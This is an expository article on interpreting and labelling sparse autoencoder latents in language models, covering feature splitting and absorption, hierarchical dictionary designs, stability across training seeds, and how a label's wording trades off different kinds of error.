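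Trying every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by decoder cosine similarity. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at the data. The rest are "reconstruction latents", which either repeat or refine something in the smaller dictionary.

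*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by two of the researchers, Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the increase from 768 to 1,536 latents.

| Effect of adding the latent | Similarity of 0.7 or less | Similarity above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction improves | 628 | 281 |
| Reconstruction gets worse | 29 | 598 |

The threshold predicts the effect correctly for 1,226 of the 1,536 latents, or 80 per cent. Most of the exceptions resemble an older latent but still add something. The smaller dictionary has only 768 latents, so at least 111 of the 879 on the right must share their closest relative with another latent, as they would after a split. Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of equal size and found that 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, so about 6 per cent would count as new without an increase in size, compared with 43 per cent here.

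One of the new latents fires on "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary respond to "suggest" and "note" (similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to protection and security (0.30). None of these is a broader version of "make sure", so there is no older label to narrow. A labeller who assumed that every latent in a large dictionary is a fragment of a broader one might look for a restriction that doesn't exist.

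The weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 is a clear case of refinement. In the dictionary of 49,152, Bussmann and Leask found separate latents for individual days and others that fire on several days. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions. "Weekdays" fits the old latent, "Monday" fits one of the new ones, and the latents for several days need a label of intermediate generality.

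### Colours and shapes

A larger dictionary can also combine concepts that a smaller one kept apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so describing a blue square takes two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square takes only one.

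| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What a latent stands for | One colour or one shape | One colour with one shape |
| Active latents for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Latents that fire on every blue object | 1 | 0 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct all nine objects perfectly, but the larger one does so with less total activation, so a penalty on activity favours it, just as the penalty favours absorption. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and all decoder vectors have length 1, the total activation for each object is 2 in the smaller dictionary and √2 (about 1.41) in the larger one. This saving doesn't depend on any connection between blue and square, so the larger dictionary would pair them even if the model treats colour and shape as entirely separate.

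If all nine objects are equally common, the label "blue" has a precision of only one third for the blue-square latent, because the latent does not activate on blue circles or blue triangles. The label "square" has the same precision, so the label has to name both properties.

Combinations also explain some of the merging. The blue-square latent has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", just above the threshold of 0.7, so the method would link it to both. If a latent combined three properties equally, such as a large blue square, its similarity to each would be only 0.577, and the method would classify it as new even though the smaller dictionary contained all three properties. A labeller who finds no close relative should therefore check whether the latent is a combination of the three or four nearest latents.

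### "Einstein" taken apart

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first, a GPT-2 dictionary. This second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, rewrites each decoder vector as a sum of vectors from its own list of 2,304 "meta-latents", using four on average.

A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These meta-latents resemble latents in ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction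 became only slightly worse.

These sums are approximate because the meta-latents explain 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45 per cent might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

The researchers also tested whether a latent can be identified from the descriptions of its meta-latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini these descriptions and asked it to pick the best match from five labels, the latent's own and four from random latents. The model chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. We would expect this score from a model that could identify the right label for about two thirds of the latents and guessed the rest.

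The test was fairly easy, because labels from random latents will seldom be about German scientists. A harder version would offer Heisenberg and Planck as the alternatives. The descriptions of the meta-latents may also have made the right answer easier to pick, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the labels and examples of the latents that use those meta-latents, including the latent being tested.

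"Einstein" is still the right label for a latent that fires on Einstein, because "famous German scientist" would also cover Planck. The decomposition describes what the latent adds to the reconstruction, which can be broader than the set of texts it fires on. As with the latent for "short", switching off the Einstein latent would therefore also remove some broader information, here about science and Germany.

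Some splits produce latents with no recognisable meaning of their own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an example from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. A simple two-valued property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts that had nothing recognisable in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. The survey also describes a data distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Training can therefore favour a split even if the resulting latents don't correspond to anything meaningful. An honest label for one of the ten GPT-2 latents would include the name of the property and a note that the latent covers an unexplained part of it.

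### Broad latents that survive, and one that returns

Many latents in smaller dictionaries reappear in larger ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent were persistent for one model and 69 per cent for the other. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.

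These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who measured what share of the larger dictionary's latents resembled something in the smaller one. A large dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still consist mainly of new or finer ones. Peng and colleagues found that their larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. In the dictionary of 131,072 latents, they could trace series of increasingly specific latents, such as one for music, one for jazz and one for John Coltrane.

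They also found broad latents that disappeared at middle sizes and came back at larger ones. The table follows the latent that best matches inputs starting with "a" and gives, for each two-letter beginning, the share of inputs on which it fires.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

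"Starts with a" is a good label for the general latent in the dictionaries of size 512 and 131,072, but it is much too broad at size 2,048. At that size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of the "a" inputs that the general latent misses, and each of their directions includes part of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary also has latents for the two-letter beginnings, but the general latent fires alongside them.

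Peng and colleagues explain the change with an example about pets. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. If a dictionary has room for only one latent for these concepts, it learns a direction that is mostly "pet", and the latent fires on both animals. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and neither latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

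The dictionaries also differed in how many latents could be active at once. The limit was 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents and 128 for the two largest. When the researchers raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to match the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. A labeller comparing two dictionaries should therefore note how many latents each has active at once, as well as its size.

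The embedding models in this study turn each whole text into one vector. The base64 and "Einstein" cases come from the internal activations of language models, and the researchers suggest testing the theory on those next. Still, their results show that a label in a large dictionary need not be narrow. If a latent in a dictionary of 131,072 latents fires on everything about music, "music" is the right label, and a labeller who expects something more specific may invent a restriction.

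### Comparing a latent with its relatives

The surest way to find the right level is to look at what related latents in other dictionaries cover. The labeller needs at least one smaller and one larger dictionary for the same layer of the same model, and it is best to start with those close in size to the latent's own. If the related latents in these dictionaries fire on the same texts as the latent, they don't help define its limits, and the labeller should try sizes further away.

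The quickest way to search is by decoder cosine similarity, which works well for closely related latents. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, above a similarity of 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly latents fired. But decoder similarity does not always predict firing. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that, even in dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire in proportion. In the first case, for example, one latent could add a direction in English texts and the other could add the same direction in French texts.

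Low similarity is especially uninformative. Based on how Peng and colleagues report the directions are composed, the "ab" latent in the dictionary of size 2,048 should have a similarity of only about 0.4 with the general "a" latent in the dictionary of size 512, from which it evidently split. A search with a similarity threshold of 0.7 would miss this relationship.

The labeller should therefore also search by activations, which means running the same texts through both dictionaries. An ordinary cosine similarity between two latents' activations has a drawback here. In an idealised split, where narrow latents divide up a broad one's activations between them, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

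similarity of the broad latent to narrow latent i = √(mᵢ / m)

where m is the sum of the broad latent's squared activations and mᵢ is the part that falls on texts belonging to narrow latent i. A narrow latent that takes over a quarter of the total has a similarity of 0.5, and one that takes over a twenty-fifth has a similarity of 0.2, although both are perfect sub-cases.

Bricken and colleagues avoided this with a masked cosine similarity. They computed the similarity using only the tokens on which one latent fires, then only those on which the other fires, and took the higher result. This is 1 for the perfect sub-case at any size. They treated two latents as related if their masked similarity exceeded about 0.4. The method is still incomplete, since they had to find the finer "P" latents by reading examples.

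After finding some candidates, the labeller compares where they fire. Suppose the French-cities latent in the invented example comes from a middle-sized dictionary and fires on 200 of 100,000 snippets, and the labeller has found one related latent in a smaller dictionary and two in a larger one.

| Relative | Fires on | Together with the latent | Without the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smaller dictionary) | 1,900 | 194 | 1,706 |
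| B (larger dictionary) | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| C (larger dictionary) | 45 | 42 | 3 |

The 1,706 snippets on which A fires alone can serve as hard negatives. If they are about French wine, grammar and elections, "France or French" is too broad. B fires on Paris, and C fires on Marseille and Nice. The latent fires on nearly all the snippets in both groups, so neither "Paris" nor "Mediterranean ports" is broad enough. If B and C never fire on the same snippet, the latent also fires on 82 snippets where neither of them does. These mention Lyon, Lille and Toulouse, so the label that fits everything is "French cities".

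If the latent fired on none of B's snippets, its label would need "except Paris". If A fired on the same 200 snippets as the latent and on few others, the two would probably be the same latent in two dictionaries and should have the same label, because different labels would wrongly suggest that the latent had split.

A latent for a combination of two properties has two relatives in the smaller dictionary that both fire nearly everywhere it does. Two such relatives don't prove that the latent is a combination, because a latent for dogs could have relatives for "mammals" and "animals", and all mammals are animals. The relatives of a combination, such as "blue" and "square", each fire on many texts where the other doesn't. If the latent also doesn't fire on blue circles or red squares, its label should join the two properties with "and" or an adjective, as in "blue squares".

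The comparison must use the texts, because the relatives' existing labels may be at the wrong level. It should also include other latents in the same dictionary. For example, the base64 letter latent and the base64 digit latent have the same broad relative in the smaller dictionary, and only comparing them with each other shows what detail each label needs.

### Dictionaries with levels built in

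These comparisons are necessary because an ordinary autoencoder learns a flat list of latents, with nothing to show which are broad. Several newer designs build in levels of generality.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries. Their main version has 65,536 latents. During training, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

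This increases the error that skipping causes. In the example of the word "short", the activation vector is again f₁ + f₂, with the "begins with S" latent in the first group and the "short" latent in a later one. If the "begins with S" latent skips the word, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, it supplies f₁ and the error falls to 1. In an ordinary autoencoder the "short" latent could supply the missing f₁, but here the first group must reconstruct the vector without it.

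With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same general type. It needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoder explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

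Bussmann and colleagues also give an example from dictionaries trained on a small model of children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 also has separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its broad latent still fires on both names, so "female words" and "Lily" are both accurate labels in that dictionary.

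The training loss encourages this arrangement but doesn't enforce it. If a general and a specific latent are in the same group, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, and the protection disappears. The design also doesn't record which latents belong together, so a labeller still has to find related latents. A low position in the list suggests that a latent is broad but doesn't show what it is about. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, nothing ensures that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

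Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make the link explicit by giving each latent in their top-level dictionary its own small dictionary of, for instance, 16 or 64 children. The children can fire only when their parent does, and only the strongest active child is used. The design follows earlier findings that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction for what makes a corgi different from other dogs. The parent latent supplies the "dog" direction, and the child supplies the direction specific to corgis.

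This guarantees that a child never fires without its parent and that no two children of one parent fire on the same token, but a child's concept may still fall outside the parent's label. In one of their examples, a parent labelled "marriage" has children for divorce, engagement and marriage. Divorce isn't a kind of marriage, so a better label for the parent might be "marriage, including engagement and divorce". The third child then needs a narrower label, such as "weddings and married life". The design also keeps the strongest child however weak it is, so some of a child's activations may mean only that none of its siblings fitted better.

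*Tree SAE* arranges its latents in up to four layers and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier layer or none. As in the design of Muchane and colleagues, a child's activation is set to zero when its parent does not fire, but several children of one parent can fire together. During training, the method moves children that never fire to parents with more left to explain. The loss requires the first layer alone to reconstruct the activations, then the first two together, and so on, which should push parents to contribute to their children's concepts. The researchers acknowledge that some assigned parent-child pairs are still unrelated and that many latents never fire.

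Both designs give each child latent a single parent. This works for families such as dog breeds, but a latent for blue squares would have to go under either "blue" or "square", so its place in the tree would show only half of its meaning.

### Why firing together is not enough

In dictionaries without assigned parents, researchers usually look for a latent that fires nearly every time another one does. If "dog" fires wherever "corgi" fires, "dog" looks like the parent. The usual measure is the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active:

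coverage = (tokens on which both fire) / (tokens on which the child fires)

A parent latent must have high coverage of its child, but a very frequent latent also has high coverage of many unrelated latents. One such latent in *Tree SAE* fires on a fifth of all tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Excluding these latents doesn't solve the problem, because any activation above zero counts towards coverage. Another latent responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and weekdays, but it also fires very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". It therefore counts, by coverage, as the parent of a latent that fires on those words.

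Of the four versions of the measure compared, the one that recorded only whether each latent was on or off gave the highest share of sound pairs. Counting activations by strength lowered that share.

They add a second condition, which concerns direction. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and treat the probe's direction, d*, as the child's true concept. With d_c and d_p as the decoder directions of child and parent, the score is

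min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the concept. The time latent scores well with a child for Monday and poorly with one for political parties. A separate probe is necessary because the decoder directions of a parent and child in the same dictionary can be almost at right angles. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average similarity between the two directions was 0.04 in one of the tree-structured dictionaries and 0.06 in an ordinary one.

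Comparing directions alone would also fail. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches the Monday concept slightly better than the time latent does, presumably because "Monday" starts with "Mon". But the prefix latent doesn't cover the child's activations, so the first condition rules it out.

A labeller can check both conditions before borrowing a parent's label. "Monday" can safely become "expressions of time: Monday", so a reader can see which parent the latent belongs to. The labeller should label the political latent from its own examples as "names of US political parties", with no mention of time.

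## Whether a latent has one correct label

One dictionary has a latent for weekdays, and a larger dictionary for the same layer has a latent for Monday. Both labels can be accurate even though the language model is the same. Asking which label is correct could mean asking which texts the latent fires on, which short description best fits those texts, or whether the latent matches something the language model itself computes with. People who disagree about a label often disagree about the model, even when they agree about where the latent fires.

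### Where a latent fires, and which label fits

Where a latent fires is a matter of fact once we fix the dictionary, the texts and the threshold. The encoder is a formula, so two people who run the same texts through the same model and dictionary get the same activations. They may still seem to disagree if they use different thresholds. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge latent mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge, and estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10 per cent of its activations. Templeton and colleagues based the label on strong activations. The two claims concern different sets of texts, so both can be true.

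The texts on which a latent fires may not have a single best description. Descriptions need a length limit, because otherwise the best one would be a list of all those texts. Even with a limit, two labels can tie. In a corpus with no Persian, Urdu or other language that shares the script, "Arabic" and "Arabic script" cover the same texts, so any measure gives them the same score. Adding Persian newspapers to the corpus would break the tie.

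Near ties are probably more common. In the invented example, "French cities" has an F1 of 0.93. Suppose "large French cities" covers 180 snippets, of which 176 activate the latent. Its precision is 0.98 and its recall 0.88, which also gives an F1 of 0.93. Either label could score higher on a new sample of snippets. A latent can therefore have several good labels, but many others, such as "France or French" in this example, would still be wrong.

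### An ideal set of features

Whether a latent matches something in the model is much harder to settle. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which training would recover if the dictionary were large enough. In their picture, the model gives similar directions to features with similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next. If a dictionary has too few latents, each one summarises a group of ideal features. A "weekdays" latent would then be a summary, and "Monday" would be closer to what the model uses.

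One argument that the finer units are real is that they would help the model predict the next word more precisely. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately and added their effects on the scores for the next word, a physics context would change the score of "Lagrangian" by the same amount after "the" as after "quickly". A unit for "the" in physics could raise that score specifically after "the". The researchers think that models use such units to some extent, but accept that the sparsity penalty may be responsible for some of these latents.

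Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). They showed through stitching experiments that smaller dictionaries lack information found in larger ones, and they broke latents such as "Einstein" into broader parts by analysing decoder directions. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task.

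Only part of this evidence counts against the conjecture. Leask and colleagues found that their dictionaries were incomplete, which is to be expected if the ideal set requires a huge dictionary. The decomposition is a bigger problem because it suggests that larger dictionaries may be moving away from indivisible units. But being able to write a direction as a sum doesn't show that the model builds it that way. Einstein's direction could lie close to those for "German" and "scientist" because the model treats him much like other German scientists, which is how Bricken and colleagues explain similar directions in general. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

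A result from Peng and colleagues also counts against the conjecture. Their largest dictionary has a latent for inputs that start with "a" alongside latents for "ab" and "ap". The broad latent is not a substitute for missing narrow ones, so a lack of room does not always explain why a dictionary has a broad latent.

### Whether models consist of features at all

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions an assumption behind this debate. He distinguishes the weak claim that models represent some features as directions from the strong claim that such directions account for everything a model does. He considers the weak claim well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many such directions doesn't show that there is nothing else to find.

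One of Smith's arguments is a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we then have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to treating a label as an explanation of the model's understanding. It doesn't rule out discrete features, since a direction can have a definite role in a computation without understanding anything. Smith finds this weaker position, which leaves open what the directions mean, more defensible, but he remains sceptical of it.

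He also argues that some representations may be tacit. A chess program could rank moves with an explicit rule about the position, or it could search possible continuations without storing any such rule. If a latent fired reliably on positions where sacrificing a piece is a good move, "good sacrifices" would be an accurate label even if the program had no component for judging sacrifices.

A commenter on the essay doubted that any experiment could distinguish a model without such features from one whose features humans can't interpret. Smith replied that finding a structure that has a clear role in the computation but doesn't fit the feature picture would be evidence against the strong claim. In a later review, he wrote that he should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

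### Giraffes and fat giraffes

A dictionary could be easy to label and still misleading. Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and its remaining layers draw the animal from those numbers. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the later layers, using requests for many animals. A penalty on activity could favour latents such as "giraffe" and "elephant" over a latent for size, because a giraffe latent would be active only when someone requests a giraffe, while a size latent would be active for every drawing. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe".

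All these labels would be accurate, but the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. With suitable values for the fifty numbers, the model would draw a unicorn even if it had never seen one. To understand how it draws, we would need to know about size and furriness, and a larger dictionary would take us further from them.

Unlike this model, a language model does many kinds of task, but only a few at a time. The attributes of animals are irrelevant when it is writing a Latin sentence, so even a latent for size could be inactive on most texts. Dictionary space is also limited. If a model had 1,000 tasks with 50 attributes each, 50,000 latents could cover every attribute, but giving each task 1,000 latents for specific combinations would take a million. A dictionary of 65,536 latents would have room for all the attributes but not all the combinations. Pressure to cover other tasks might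 therefore keep its latents closer to the attributes.

This reply makes the giraffe problem less likely at moderate dictionary sizes, but a much larger dictionary would still have room for the combinations. The thought experiment shows that labels can be accurate and splitting orderly even when the model uses neither the coarse concept nor the fine one. It doesn't show that language models work like the drawing program.

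### Concepts that vary continuously

Some concepts may have no natural division into units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied years, temperatures, colours and days of the week in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay along a curve or surface, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually. This suggests the model uses positions along the curve.

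A dictionary can represent such a curve in two main ways. A small group of latents can be active at every point, with their strengths giving the position, or each latent can cover one stretch. The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder and found a mixture of the two ways, with many overlapping latents. On the curve representing years, most dictionaries had some latents that each fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

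Suppose one dictionary divides temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees into four equal ranges and another divides them into five. The second has a latent for 16 to 24 degrees, which overlaps the first dictionary's 10-to-20 and 20-to-30 ranges. Both dictionaries can have accurate labels, but the boundaries depend on the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret the whole group of latents. They look for groups by testing which latents fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for temperature and colour, and revealed one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

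The table shows how the same kind of splitting could arise from different models.

| What the model uses | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Which latents match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate unit for each weekday | "weekdays" | "Monday" | The finer ones |
| Colour and shape, separately | "blue", "square" | "blue square" | The coarser ones |
| Size, furriness and other attributes | "giraffe" | "fat giraffe" | Neither |
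| A position on a temperature scale | "warm" | "20 to 25 degrees" | Neither on its own |

Splitting therefore doesn't show which latents are real. Researchers have to test how the model behaves to tell these cases apart. For example, if the model uses colour and shape separately, changing a square from blue to red should affect the relevant computations in the same way as changing a circle from blue to red.

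### Dictionaries trained with different random seeds

If every training run produced the same latents, it would be easier to believe that they belong to the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

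By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One, labelled "abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases", had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show a large contrast, but it shows that a latent can have an accurate label and still be absent from another run.

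The falling overlap doesn't suggest that larger dictionaries converge on an ideal set. The conjecture could still be true if small dictionaries all learn the same common features, while larger ones learn different selections from many rare features. The overlap would then rise again only when a dictionary was large enough to include nearly all the rare features, and the comparisons so far don't show such a rise.

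For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

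Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which roughly compensated for how rarely unstable latents fire. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. A label about a fragment of a word is therefore a mild sign that the latent may not reappear.

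Although the unstable latents differed between runs, their directions lay mostly in the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two directions that aren't parallel can describe a plane, so different runs ended up with different ones. A label for an individual latent in such a region therefore describes a direction specific to that run, even if the region itself is a property of the model.

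The share of unstable latents also depends on the kind of autoencoder. In a standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable, compared with 9.8 per cent in a TopK autoencoder with about the same number active. But the standard autoencoder explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations and the TopK one explained 89 per cent, so more stable latents can come with a less complete description of the model.

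Finding the same latent in repeated runs is also limited evidence that the model uses it. The sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent in every run, so one could appear every time even if the model kept colour and shape separate. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries for two language models trained from different seeds and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each latent's activations and those of its closest counterpart, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that most of the latents are accidents of a single run, but both models were trained on the same data, and both dictionaries with the same method.

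A good label proves little by itself, as a control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows. They trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred between runs, yet these dictionaries could still get high detection scores, because the text has patterns of its own and even an untrained network passes some of them on.

### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a goal for dictionaries that doesn't depend on finding a single true set of features. They want latents to serve as atomic interpretable units, the basic items to which an explanation assigns credit. A good dictionary would match latents to concepts one to one, cover every concept, have no latents that never fire, and have few latents active on any input.

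These criteria only make sense for a given list of concepts. If the list contains "weekday" as a single concept, seven latents for individual days are redundant. If it contains each day as a separate concept, one weekday latent mixes several concepts. Zhang and Wang recognise this by fixing the concepts at a stated level of detail. Their framework can therefore be used to evaluate a dictionary once someone has chosen a level, but not to choose the level.

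The evaluation covered more than 600 dictionaries. For each latent sampled, a language model used its label to rank three texts with low, medium and high activation. Random ordering would be correct 17 per cent of the time. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven kinds of autoencoder, but researchers might have expected the most active latents to be the easiest to label. Near-duplicates were also more common in the most active quarter, typically 1.64 times the average for active latents.

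One of their examples shows that a label based on where a latent fires can be accurate and still miss what the latent does. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test data, but only seven times together, so they need different labels. But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active, the two directions changed the model's output in almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

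Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, in which several latents write much the same thing in different contexts. Someone studying the model's output could reasonably give the two latents one broader label, such as "a word that introduces a noun". The example covers one pair and one family of prompts, but such pairs may not be rare. Of the latent pairs with closely aligned decoder directions, 21.5 per cent fired mostly at different positions, although the researchers did not test whether the two latents in every such pair have the same effect.

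### Correct relative to a dictionary

Given these disagreements, a modest position is that a label is correct relative to a dictionary, a body of text and a threshold. "Weekdays" and "Monday" can then both be correct, and a labeller can check either without first settling what features are. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations. A researcher looking for requests for giraffe drawings can use the giraffe latent even if the model produces the drawings from fifty numbers.

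This position fits what labellers measure, and it is enough for finding or sorting texts. But it doesn't let us infer anything about the model directly from a label. A latent for Monday doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for Monday, nor do two labels show that the model makes two distinctions.

The absence of a label is even weaker evidence. An auditor who finds no latent labelled "deception" can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because another training run or a different dictionary size might have produced one. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, of 22 safety-relevant latents Anthropic listed for its dictionary of one million latents, only seven had a related latent on the list for its dictionary of 34 million. The lists were probably not exhaustive, so the true number may be higher. Still, an auditor who relied on either list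 alone would have missed some of the topics on the other.

Claims about the model need further evidence. A latent is less likely to be an accident of training if it recurs across seeds and sizes. If nothing similar appears in a network with random weights, the latent is more likely to depend on something the model learned. To show that the model uses what the label describes, researchers also have to change the activations and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues did this in their first-letter experiments. Their results support the claim that the model uses the information that "short" begins with S, even though the latent labelled "begins with S" doesn't fire on that word.

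## Wording the label for its use and reading its score

An accurate label can still be the wrong one for its reader. Almost every short label leaves out some texts that activate the latent and covers some that don't, so the labeller has to decide which of these errors matters less, given what the reader wants to do with the latent.

### What each use can tolerate

Suppose it costs m when the latent fires on a text that the label doesn't cover, and s when the latent stays silent on a text that the label does cover. The total cost of a label is then

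cost = m × (activating texts outside the label) + s × (silent texts inside the label)

Two people might use the invented French-cities latent in different ways. The first searches the dictionary's labels for latents that fire on a given snippet, as an auditor might. Missing the latent adds 300 minutes of later work, while opening the page of an irrelevant latent wastes one minute. The second uses the latent to find texts on the subject that its label names. Discarding a wrongly selected text takes one minute, and missing a text on the subject adds ten. The table gives the total minutes for each person if they go through all 100,000 snippets.

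| Label | Activating snippets outside the label | Silent snippets inside it | Cost of searching | Cost of selecting texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 124 | 4 | 37,204 | 164 |
| "French cities" | 10 | 20 | 3,020 | 210 |
| "France or French" | 2 | 1,802 | 2,402 | 18,022 |

The latent fires on the same 200 snippets in every row, and only the user's expectations change. The searcher does best with "France or French", despite its precision of 0.10, because a wasted look does little harm. The person selecting texts does best with "Paris", because the latent misses only four of the snippets that fit this label.

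Both results depend on one kind of error being much worse than the other. "France or French" beats "French cities" only if m is more than about 223 times s, and "Paris" beats it only if s is more than about seven times m. "French cities" is best for all ratios in between, so it is the sensible choice for a labeller who doesn't know how people will use the label. Selecting texts doesn't always favour a narrow label. With the label "Paris", someone who automatically deletes every selected text would lose 124 snippets about Lyon and other places, and might consider that worse than missing a few.

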